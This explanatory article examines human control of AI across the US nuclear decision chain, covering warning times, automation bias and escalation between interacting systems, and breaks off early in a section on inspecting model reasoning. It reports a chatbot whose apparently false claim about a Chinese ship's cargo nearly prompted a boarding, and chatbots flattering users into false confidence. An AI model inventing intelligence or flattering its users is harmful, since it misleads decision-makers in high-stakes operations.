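# Human control of AI in nuclear operations when machines are faster or better informed than their operators

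## Nuclear operations and the people in the decision chain

Nuclear operations are the warning, planning, decisions, orders and actions by which a state keeps its nuclear forces ready or uses them. They rely on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that link warning of an attack to a leader's decision, and that decision to the forces. Computers have been part of NC3 since the 1950s, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now expanding their role.

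Several nuclear-armed governments promise that a person will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. A president who chooses from options on a screen, because of a warning that nobody in the room has time to check, has legally made that decision. It is harder to say how much of the decision was the president's own, since that depends on what happened earlier in the chain.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes two demands that an NC3 system must meet at once, usually called positive and negative control. Positive control means that the forces can always carry out a valid order. Negative control means that nobody can use a weapon without the president's explicit authorisation. These demands conflict because a change that moves an order faster and through fewer hands also gives people fewer chances to notice a mistake.

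### From sensor to weapon

The American decision chain is the best documented. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from a US think tank (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), cites estimates that the chain includes more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. But the path from a foreign launch to a US launch has only about six links.

In the first step, detection, satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of a rocket launch, and ground radars track the object as it flies. Software raises an alert when the readings exceed preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path. Saltini and her co-authors describe a rule in the United States that two independent sensor systems must detect the threat. Hays adds that the two should work on different physical principles, as infrared and radar do, so that one kind of fault cannot cause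 false readings in both. Outside specialists call this "dual phenomenology", though Hays notes that the term does not occur in any unclassified US government document.

The next step is to assess whether this is an attack, how large it is, and where it will land. A system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment merges the sensor feeds. Software calculates each incoming weapon's path, likely point of impact and time remaining, and checks the tracks against intelligence databases for signs of a false alarm. Human analysts verify the output. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches North American airspace, has long been responsible for this step. The warning also goes to the National Military Command Center, where senior officials review it against further sources. Hays recounts that during the Cold War the United States kept this work separate from the command that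 would carry out a strike, to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

The next step is advising the leader. The central figure is the head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), a post Admiral Richard Correll has held since December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). STRATCOM runs both nuclear operations and the NC3 enterprise. Software in its command centre and in NORAD's shows the people who confer with the president the options and their consequences.

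The president alone decides whether to launch, and would have tens of minutes at best. Pre-programmed software then composes an authenticated command signal, the emergency action message. The message has to get through even if the attack has destroyed part of the network. Transmitters at about ten fixed sites broadcast at very low frequencies, which penetrate seawater to some depth and so reach submerged submarines. Navy E-6B aircraft can receive an order in flight and rebroadcast it to forces that have lost contact with the ground.

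The crews of bombers, missile silos and submarines carry out orders to use nuclear weapons. Many weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without authorisation.

Much less is publicly known about the other large arsenals. Saltini and her co-authors describe Russia's system as similar to the American one in age and scale, with hundreds of nodes under a single decision-maker. China's is simpler and newer, so its engineers do not have to fit modern software to Cold War hardware. China's leadership keeps tight control of its nuclear forces, but open sources do not show who does what at each link in the chain. In India and Pakistan, authorities led by each country's prime minister decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

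### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and officials use three phrases to describe a person's place in an automated process. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can approve or stop the action in time, whether by design or in effect. A supervisor who has a stop button but learns of the action after it is over is therefore out of the loop, even if the job is officially supervision.

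The phrases apply to single actions, so a general assurance about "the loop" can cover less than it seems to. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, then the Air Force's senior staff officer for nuclear matters, told a panel audience that there would always be a human in the loop. He meant the president, so his assurance covers only one of the six links in the chain. In its 2025 statement to Congress, which Hays quotes, STRATCOM went further and promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. This promise is far more demanding if "informing" includes the work of the warning centres and the planning staff, but its scope also depends heavily on which actions count as critical.

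A second, more important distinction is between formal and effective control. Formal control is the legal or procedural right to decide. Effective control is the ability to change the outcome for one's own reasons, which requires time, knowledge and means. In an invented case, an officer in a warning centre must confirm every alert before it goes up the chain. The screen shows a track, the label "ballistic missile" and a confidence of 96 per cent. The officer has thirty seconds to decide, cannot call up the raw radar data and has no second source to consult. Under the rules, the officer can stop an alert by refusing to confirm it, and so has full formal control. But the officer has almost no effective control, because any reason to refuse this alert would apply equally to the next one. The officer can only confirm every alert or block some at random.

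### What machines have long done

The first large automated system in this field was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, which guarded North America against Soviet bombers from the late 1950s. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, describes it as the world's first computer network. SAGE combined data from hundreds of radars into a single picture of the sky and cued fighters and missiles towards particular aircraft. Until then people had done both jobs by hand, at great speed, so SAGE was artificial intelligence by the standards of the 1950s.

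Missiles arrive in minutes, where bombers took hours, and as the time shrank the United States handed more of the routine work to computers. According to Saltini and her co-authors, American software now characterises threats, tracks the readiness of the forces without anyone having to telephone round, presents options to leaders and composes the launch message after a human decision. Across the six links, people now do little without software beyond making the decision itself and carrying out the crews' final actions. None of these programs may order a launch, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still calls American early warning "semi-automated", with human operators interpreting the sensor data.

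Most of this older software follows rules that engineers wrote. The same input always gives the same output, and an inspector can trace why. Mishra and Reiner (2025) observe in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that security planners have historically preferred such systems for nuclear work because people can predict and verify the systems' reasoning.

In machine learning, engineers supply examples instead of writing the rule, and the software derives a rule from them. A programmer might once have specified the speed and altitude above which an object counts as a missile, whereas a learning system derives that boundary from many labelled tracks. The result may be more accurate but is usually much harder to inspect. Agahi describes a program of this type that the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. To reduce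 false tracks, it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. The weakness of such systems is that their examples come mostly from peacetime, since crises and wars are rare. McDonnell and colleagues warn that the same event can call for opposite responses in peace and in war.

Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and software agents, are relevant to the advice link in the decision chain. Warning software processes tracks and temperatures, whereas a language model can read and summarise intelligence reports, compare courses of action and draft a paper for a commander. In 2023, McDonnell and colleagues outlined an AI tool that would replicate or augment a leader's staff. Simple versions would sort data and flag patterns, while advanced ones would develop options and answer questions. Such a tool would supply arguments, which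 are harder for a busy reader to check than the calculations earlier machines supplied.

### Where AI is in use and where it is only a proposal

On the public record, the American chain stands roughly as follows.

| Link | Who acts | State of automation and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensor operators | Rule-based alerts in use; machine-learning filters in development |
| Assessment | NORAD, National Military Command Center | AI sensor fusion in use; Pentagon seeking faster fused alerts |
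| Advice | STRATCOM commander and staff | Option software in use; AI decision support in development |
| Decision | President | No AI; officials rule it out |
| Transmission | Command centres, relay aircraft | Automatic message composition in use; AI routing only proposed |
| Execution | Bomber, missile and submarine crews | No public sign of AI in weapon release |

The clearest case of AI in use is Pathfinder, a NORAD program that Mishra and Reiner describe. It combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a common picture, so operators can assess threats faster. The data used to be in separate systems, and nobody at NORAD could see all of it together.

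In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Peck's summary of the specification in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software should merge video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports, and display results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two. Its alerts should carry confidence scores and be usable with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop, or in an automated process. Under this specification, a user could later change the human's role without buying a new system. The project concerns missile defence and threats in space, not nuclear launch, but missile warning is also the first thing a nuclear commander needs, and most NC3 systems serve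 both conventional and nuclear missions.

The evidence on the advice link is a statement of intent. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at STRATCOM, said in October 2024 that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". A month later he said he wanted such tools so that, if a president told him what to do, he could come back with options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours. He also wanted help with reconnaissance data and with knowing the state of his own forces.

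Using AI to transmit nuclear orders is still only an idea. At the panel that TWZ covered, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, proposed that AI pick the fastest and most secure route for an order from the leader to the "shooter". He said a human operator could not work out the safest path with signals going in a hundred directions, some of them compromised. He also insisted on a human in the loop, because AI is only as good as its data and nobody could tell from the output whether the data were corrupt. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because an operator who cannot find the safe route unaided cannot easily confirm that the software has found it, unless the operator has an independent way to check.

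The Air Force reportedly explored making its new B-21 bomber able to fly without a crew. General Robin Rand, who was in charge of the bomber force in 2016, said he wanted a person aboard for nuclear missions.

Much of the information about AI in nuclear operations is secret, so writers fill the gaps by inference, as Saltini and her co-authors acknowledge doing. For example, they expect AI in the next version of a Navy data link, although the manufacturer's description does not mention it. They also judge it "highly likely" that advanced AI is already entering NC3, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. That conclusion seems premature. Testing a language model on nuclear questions at Los Alamos is very different from using one in a warning centre, and the public record does not establish whether any large language model is part of the American launch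 chain.

Russia and China disclose less than the United States. McDonnell and colleagues report that Russia is working on AI for early warning, command systems and air and missile defence because it fears that American advances will make its retaliatory forces vulnerable. Russian military writers insist on a human in the loop for nuclear operations, though doubts remain about Perimeter, a retaliatory system that can reportedly run partly by itself. Chinese military writers expect AI to dominate future warfare, but authoritative Chinese sources contain very little about AI in China's own nuclear forces. The study concludes that China will probably at least consider a wide range of uses, but the evidence supports only a guess based on general enthusiasm for AI.

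Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Officers responsible for nuclear forces have sounded far more enthusiastic. Neuman said in 2025 that without AI "we're going to lose, and I'm not interested in losing".

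The two accounts are compatible, because Neuman and Cotton described in 2024 and 2025 what they wanted, while Scharre and Depp describe where the effort was going in mid-2026. The low priority given to nuclear AI is less reassuring than it sounds, though, because intelligence analysis and planning also make up the assessment and advice links of the decision chain. Where nuclear and conventional staffs share systems, a tool bought for one kind of war is available for the other, so AI could reach nuclear planning without anyone having made nuclear AI a priority. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on the sort of product now on its way.

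At each link, then, effective control depends on whether a person has time to intervene and knows enough to judge. A person can meet one condition without the other. Neuman's operator could have all day and still be unable to tell a safe route from a compromised one, and an expert who understands every sensor in the network cannot intervene when an alert passes from one machine to another in two seconds.

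## How machine speed removes the time to intervene

A leader who learns of an incoming nuclear attack gets whatever time the rest of the decision chain has not used up. The missile's flight fixes the total, and the leader's share follows by subtraction:

decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + convening advisers + transmission + launch)

The last two terms matter only if the leader wants to fire before the attack lands. This option, called launch under attack, exists mainly for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, because an enemy knows where the silos are and the missiles cannot be moved.

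### The minutes a leader has

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by minute schedule for the US response to a Russian attack with land-based missiles. Blair was a Minuteman launch officer who later became the best-known critic of the missile force's high alert. Satellites detect the rocket exhaust one minute after launch, and by minute four the warning teams must report whether their confidence in a threat to North America is high, medium or nil. Officers spend the next five minutes notifying the president and dialling in advisers, who include the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The head of STRATCOM then takes about a minute to describe the threat and the options.

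The president deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17. The Pentagon's war room then checks the president's identity against a code and sends the order. The missile crews verify the order and unlock their weapons, and the missiles leave their silos over five minutes. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30.

A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast leaves much less time. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) puts its flight at 15 minutes. It also says that the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds and that up to 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. If these figures replace the slower ones and the other steps stay the same, the two time budgets are as follows:

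| Step (minutes) | Land-based missile | Submarine missile from close range |
|---|---|---|
| Flight until the first warheads land | 27 | 15 |
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 |
| Convening advisers | 5 | 5 |
| Briefing the president | 1 | 0.5 |
| Transmission and launch | 10 | 5 |
| Left for the decision | 7 | 0.5 |

These numbers are rough, and they depend most on the time allowed for transmission and launch. If that takes ten minutes, the submarine column comes to minus four and a half minutes, and a president facing a land-based attack has seven minutes to decide. If it takes five, the same president would have twelve. McDonnell and colleagues allow 5 to 15 minutes for carrying out an order, a range wider than the seven minutes left for the decision.

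Other estimates for a land-based attack are mostly lower. Blair's 2018 article gives six minutes or less in some high-threat situations, and Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two or three at best. The estimates may differ partly because they are measured from different starting points. In Blair's schedule, ground radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, while the president is already deliberating. A president who waited for this second kind of sensor to confirm the attack would have two to seven minutes left.

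The president also cannot count on having advisers to consult. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over the decade before 2018, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call.

Some attacks could leave even less than half a minute. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that a submarine missile on a low, flat path could arrive in about the time that ICBMs need to launch. They found that existing American and ex-Soviet missiles could hit bomber bases this way from about 2,000 kilometres, but that hitting hardened targets such as silos would have required a new manoeuvring warhead. The CIA had judged in *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) that Soviet submarines would use standard paths. A low flight could still threaten command centres, however. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons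 Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, calls an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat for decision time. Blair's schedule also includes stealthy cruise missiles that would probably escape detection for their entire flight, leaving no time to decide before they hit.

### When a person can still intervene

The leader's budget is one instance of a more general condition. A person can intervene in a process only if

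time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the action is irreversible

Cold War bombers left ample time to intervene. In 1958 President Eisenhower approved a plan for armed bombers to take off on warning and fly to waiting points near Soviet territory. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) describes how they would circle there until they received an order to attack or go home. Bombers based in the United States needed eight hours or more to reach the point of firing, so an officer who took an hour to establish that a warning was false could still call them back.

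Because bombers could be recalled, it was reasonable to send them up on poor information. A U.S. Space Force history recounts that radar was expected to give the crews the 15 minutes they needed to take off, but no time for cautious evaluation. The warning could be evaluated once they were in the air. An ICBM cannot be recalled, so White House planners in 1960 thought it "questionable" whether the United States could ever launch one on the basis of a warning system alone.

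Defending a ship against missiles is at the other extreme. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, skimming the waves at 800 metres per second, the missile will hit in about 31 seconds. A sailor who needs ten seconds to notice the alarm, fifteen to rule out a friendly aircraft and ten to decide would need 35 seconds before even touching a control. A better display might save ten seconds, but a missile flying 50% faster would arrive about ten seconds sooner. The crew therefore has to decide beforehand whether the guns may fire by themselves.

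The two cases also differ in that the automatic gun fires if the sailor hesitates, while American missiles stay in their silos if a president does. A president who lacks time can therefore still refuse to launch, but loses the chance to find out whether refusing is right. Arguments about "machine speed" in nuclear war often skip this difference from full automation. It holds only as long as a person must act to launch the missiles, and automatic retaliation would remove that requirement.

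### How AI could shorten the time

AI can shorten the period before anyone launches a ballistic missile, and it can use up some of the time available to decide how to respond, but it cannot make the missile fly faster.

Machine speed is most likely to remove the time to intervene when AI is used in a conventional war. American, Russian and Chinese forces are adopting AI to find and strike targets sooner, and some of those targets have nuclear roles. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a leader who hears that an attack on one nuclear base has begun. If the leader believes that the enemy's AI-enabled weapons could disarm the country within minutes, waiting to learn whether other bases are under attack would seem dangerous. The leader would feel rushed because of a belief about the enemy's speed, which could be wrong.

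Strikes on sensors also increase the time needed to assess a possible attack. Chambers and colleagues point out that a conventional war may damage or destroy the sensors that warn of missiles, so assessment would take longest when leaders most feared an attack. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons could hit nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He cites an Indian attack in the 2025 war with Pakistan as a precedent, but he doesn't name the target or say what part, if any, AI played in choosing it.

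Competition could then spread the faster pace to rival countries. McDonnell and colleagues expect the United States, Russia and China each to seek the advantage of quicker decisions, causing a "downward spiral" in the time all their leaders have to decide. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues for joining this competition. It says that the whole decision cycle runs at human speed as long as a person sits at the "decide" step, and that an enemy who removes the person from its own cycle will win.

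The best evidence cited here comes from computer security. An industry tracker measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits for a committee to approve each repair will be too slow to stop such attacks.

The reasoning does not apply directly to nuclear retaliation. Its author limits it to particular kinds of decision, treating computer networks as the easier case and lethal force as a much harder one. In a network, the slower side loses what it was defending. A state whose missile submarines can survive an attack loses far less by responding an hour later, so it need not match a rival's pace. The argument is stronger for a state that doubts its own survival. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green predict in *A Stable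 Nuclear Future?* (2019) that such states will be the most willing to accept risky automation. The weaker state could therefore start a race to automate, and a stronger one could provoke it merely by appearing able to find and destroy the weaker state's forces.

Automated systems can also react to each other. McDonnell and colleagues describe one program that watches an adversary's nuclear forces and gives too much weight to a routine movement. A second program combines this output with other data into a warning for leaders. Neither program has to malfunction badly for the error to reach leaders with the apparent support of a whole system. If the adversary's software then treats the resulting alert as a sign of attack, each side's systems are reacting to the other's.

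The standard example of such a loop is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in a joint report that September. At 2.32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

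High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Dow Jones share index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, at its lowest point.

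Nobody could have noticed, understood and stopped that trading in 14 seconds. Instead, an automatic rule in the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had gone through at absurd prices.

The crash is good evidence that programs can each follow their instructions and still produce a result that none of their owners wanted. But it is a poor model of nuclear escalation because it exaggerates the speed and makes recovery look far too easy. Trading programs respond to a shared price many times a second, whereas rival nuclear forces affect each other more slowly, through sensors, vehicles that take time to move and, at present, people at several points. Both sides of every trade had also agreed to the rules of one exchange, which could halt all trading and undo the worst of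 the damage. The United States and Russia have no shared operator that could halt both their forces, and a nuclear detonation cannot be undone.

The closest parallel is probably in cyber operations or between swarms of conventional drones, where both sides' machines could respond to each other directly. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. Escalation is accidental when a state does something it did not mean to do, for instance because a system malfunctions, and inadvertent when a state acts deliberately without knowing that the act crosses an adversary's red line. Interacting software could cause either within seconds, and leaders would then have to deal with the consequences at human speed.

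### How AI could lengthen the time

Software could instead give leaders more time to decide, because any time it saves on the other steps is left for the decision. McDonnell and colleagues think AI could save time by providing faster warning and by speeding up the checking and delivery of orders. They also expect it to help leaders weigh their options and the enemy's likely response during an attack. Horowitz and colleagues agree that automation, properly used, could give leaders more time in a crisis. They add that it has already made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, although both operate in much more predictable conditions than a war.

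Blair's schedule gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. Satellites already detect a launch within a minute, so faster detection would save almost nothing. Convening advisers takes five minutes, largely because people have to reach a telephone. Assessing the attack and sending the order take three minutes each. If AI halved both, a president would have ten minutes to decide instead of seven in a land-based attack, and three and a half minutes instead of half a minute in a submarine attack. The three extra minutes would be a large improvement for someone who has to judge whether a warning is real, but they would not be enough to wait for much new evidence.

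Warning that comes before any launch could add far more time. At the start of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, according to McDonnell and colleagues, at least 36 hours passed between an American spy plane photographing Soviet forces and senior officials being alerted. Software could now sort such images within minutes and continuously monitor nuclear sites for unusual movements of vehicles or staff. Chambers and colleagues recommend better warning of this kind and note that daily American tracking of rivals' nuclear routines has declined since the Cold War. A president who knew of launch preparations a day ahead could gather advisers, move to safety and talk to the other side, none of which is possible in seven minutes.

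Earlier warning is also more ambiguous. A rocket plume shows that a rocket has been launched, whereas a convoy leaving a depot may mean an attack, an exercise or a precaution. Blair reports that the conferences now start earlier, to relieve the pressure at the end, and that presidents have several times been notified of threats that were still ambiguous. The extra hours give a leader time to calm a crisis, but also to plan a pre-emptive attack. During the Cold War, American commanders wanted warning of Soviet preparations partly so that they could strike first.

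The United States has gained time to respond to an attack before, so whether leaders keep the minutes saved is partly a question of fact. In the early 1960s a chain of radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and in the early 1970s satellites raised this to nearly 30. Launch times also fell, from up to 15 minutes for the first liquid-fuelled ICBMs, according to Burr, to seconds for the Minuteman. Leaders could have used all the time gained to deliberate.

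Declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show how plans to launch missiles on warning of an attack removed much of the time to intervene. In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and ICBMs, judged "fire on warning" the best military answer to one kind of Soviet attack but "politically unacceptable". They expected new warning systems and quicker procedures to make it easier to accept. A later report by the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas reasoned that the Minuteman missiles could be launched before Soviet warheads reached the silos if there were nearly 30 minutes' notice. By 1979 launch under attack was an option in the American war plan. According to Burr, President Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide during a false alarm around that time.

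So the warning time had doubled and the president still had only minutes. The satellites may not have caused the new plan, since Soviet missiles were becoming more numerous and more accurate, which gave planners a separate reason to want to launch US missiles before they were hit in their silos. Without the satellites, Carter would also have had less information. But the episode shows that extra warning time can make a new option possible, and that using this option can take up the extra time.

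AI could repeat this pattern, and the risk depends on what sets the deadline. During a missile attack, the flight time is fixed, so a faster assessment gives the leader more time unless someone adds a new step or a more elaborate plan. In a conventional crisis, only the adversary's pace sets the deadline. If software let staff prepare nuclear options in two minutes instead of two hours, as General Cotton hoped, the same software could give a president more time to think or lead to a decision two hours sooner. Telling which had happened would require measuring how long leaders deliberate in exercises, not just how fast their staff works, before and after such tools arrive.

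### Limits set by physics and limits set by policy

Some of the numbers in the budget are beyond anyone's control. A missile from the other side of the world takes about half an hour to arrive, and radars cannot detect it until it rises above their horizon. But the minute-17 deadline for sending an order follows from the wish to fire silo-based missiles before they are destroyed. In Blair's schedule, the submarines begin to launch between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and the bombers begin to fire hours later.

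Chambers and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a president would be rushed into a decision to launch. A president may take as long as necessary, they write, and successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack. If an enemy aimed at only a few silos, hundreds of other missiles would remain and there would be little reason to hurry. They think the pressure would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. They would still keep the option of launching under attack, because an attacker who cannot count on hitting full silos has less reason to attack. Similarly, under a directive that President Reagan signed, the United States would not depend on launching on warning but would keep Soviet planners uncertain whether it might.

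Blair answered that practice does not match the policy. He wrote that exercises still rehearsed "jamming" the president, meaning pressuring him to approve retaliation quickly, even after President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said the system was "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

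Both accounts can be true, since one concerns what a president may do and the other what a president surrounded by rehearsed officers is likely to do. Chambers and colleagues nearly concede the point when they recommend that emergency conferences not be structured to press the president for a decision. They also accept that a president who feared losing contact with the forces might feel compelled to act at once. Warheads can indeed destroy command centres, but sturdier communications would reduce that fear.

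Critics also dispute what the haste would achieve. In 1979 William Odom, a White House military adviser, objected that missiles launched under attack would hit "empty Soviet silos". According to a White House critique from the same years, a president could decide within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

The distinction matters for judging AI because software can only change how minutes are used within a deadline that policy has set. In the example above, halving the time for two steps freed three minutes. Giving up launch under attack would remove the deadline for the silo-based missiles, though it would weaken deterrence somewhat if Chambers and colleagues are right. Ford, a former US nonproliferation envoy, suggested getting past the old dispute over alert levels by judging every measure on how much effective decision time it gives a leader in a crisis. By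 that standard, faster warning and sturdier communications could both help, while a faster strike plan might not.

Many nuclear decisions would have no physical deadline. If a rival used one or two weapons in a regional war, Chambers and colleagues expect wavering allies and a worsening battlefield to create pressure to respond within hours or days. A president could still wait, and AI would affect the outcome mainly by changing the pace of the fighting around that decision. They add that leaders with plenty of time can still miscalculate because of bad assumptions, groupthink and too much information.

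## How better-informed machines weaken human judgement

A president who had a whole day to respond to a distant nuclear strike would still see almost none of the evidence firsthand. Staff and software would choose which reports the president sees, combine them into one assessment, give it a numerical confidence level and list the possible responses. The president needs this help because nobody can read the raw output of hundreds of sensors. But each step also removes something the president would need in order to disagree.

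### What each step hides

Mistakes in selecting the data are the hardest to notice. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for conventional operations, for example, takes in more than 179 data feeds, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson (cited in GZERO Media, 2026). It could once process about 1,000 targets a day, and with large language models it can process 5,000. Spending ten minutes checking each target would occupy more than 100 people for an eight-hour shift. Commanders still make the final decisions, but Manson warns that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding.

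In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI more than in any earlier conflict, as Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude sifted satellite and signals data and flagged possible targets. A commander can examine a target that the software has flagged, but nobody will know to ask for a report that it ranked too low to display.

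An American missile strike on an Iranian school that February, which killed an estimated 120 children, shows how serious the consequences of a missed report can be, though AI may not have been at fault. Investigators reportedly found that people had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that military systems had not exchanged data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Critics quickly blamed AI, whereas the former officials and insiders in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the people who had built the target lists. On either account, the military held the information that could have stopped the strike. Better software might have brought the note to someone's attention or buried it under thousands of other items.

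Fusion, the merging of many sources into one picture, hides where the sources disagreed and whether they share an origin. Suppose an attack is initially as likely as not, and a certain kind of report is nine times as likely to arrive during an attack as otherwise. One such report raises the probability of attack to 90 per cent, and two independent reports raise it to 98.8 per cent (odds of 81 to 1). If the second report is a copy of the first that came through another agency, the probability is still 90 per cent, but software that counts both will display 98.8 per cent, making the chance of a false alarm look about eight times smaller than it is.

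When a machine merges two reports into one warning, a commander who sees only the result cannot tell whether the reports share a source, and so cannot tell whether the warning meets the American rule requiring two independent sensors. An analyst who could read both reports might notice the shared source.

The confidence that a warning system displays is hard to test. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 90 per cent of the days they gave a 90 per cent chance of rain. No state has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles, so engineers must test warning software on simulations, missile trials and space launches. A figure of 96 per cent may be accurate for those tests, but an officer can't learn from it how closely a new radar track resembles them.

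People often accept such outputs anyway, which is known as automation bias. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which users of language models spent less and less time checking results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users gave them false confidence and reinforced their existing biases. Both studies concern language models in general, so they are weak evidence about trained warning crews who follow set procedures. They are more relevant to a staff officer who asks a chatbot to review a draft plan.

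Software narrows a decision when it lists the options. A leader who receives three strike plans of different sizes can choose the smallest, but may not realise that waiting for the next radar pass was also feasible. The leader has the legal right to demand more options, but can use it only after suspecting that one is missing. If AI prepared the options as quickly as General Cotton hoped, his staff would have only minutes to find what it had left out.

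### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Officials called off the operation when they discovered that an analyst had prepared the report with an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

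According to CNN's sources, as reported in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, queried the chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest (its cargo list). The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, to reach its conclusion. The sources said the analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

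This whole account comes from four anonymous sources. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

Schuler's account also does not establish why the chatbot went wrong. Three senators who asked for an investigation wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning the chatbot may have made up the claim. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failure. The chatbot might instead have misread an ambiguous manifest or relied on a faulty intercept. If it invented the cargo, that would be a reason to distrust it, but a faulty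 intercept could also have misled an analyst working without it.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. CNN's reporting suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like an ordinary intelligence product. A reader who knew that the claim came from a chatbot might have asked for the manifest at once. This is an inference, because the published accounts don't quote any readers on how they reacted.

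Humans were in the loop throughout. An analyst asked the question and issued the report, other people read it, and commanders prepared the boarding. The operation was stopped because officials "dug deeper into the report" just before it began (CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*, 2026). They had time because ships are slow and a boarding party can turn back. A president with seven minutes to judge a missile warning would not have time for the same check.

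A false claim about nuclear weapons that began on one analyst's screen put aircraft in the air. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", though that is a guess about how China would have responded to a boarding, and the error concerned a conventional operation rather than a nuclear launch. A similar error could happen again because different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, as officials told CNN, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

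### How far anyone can inspect a model's reasons

The officials caught the error by going back to the evidence. They might also have tried to examine the chatbot's reasoning, but that is much harder than tracing a rule in older software.

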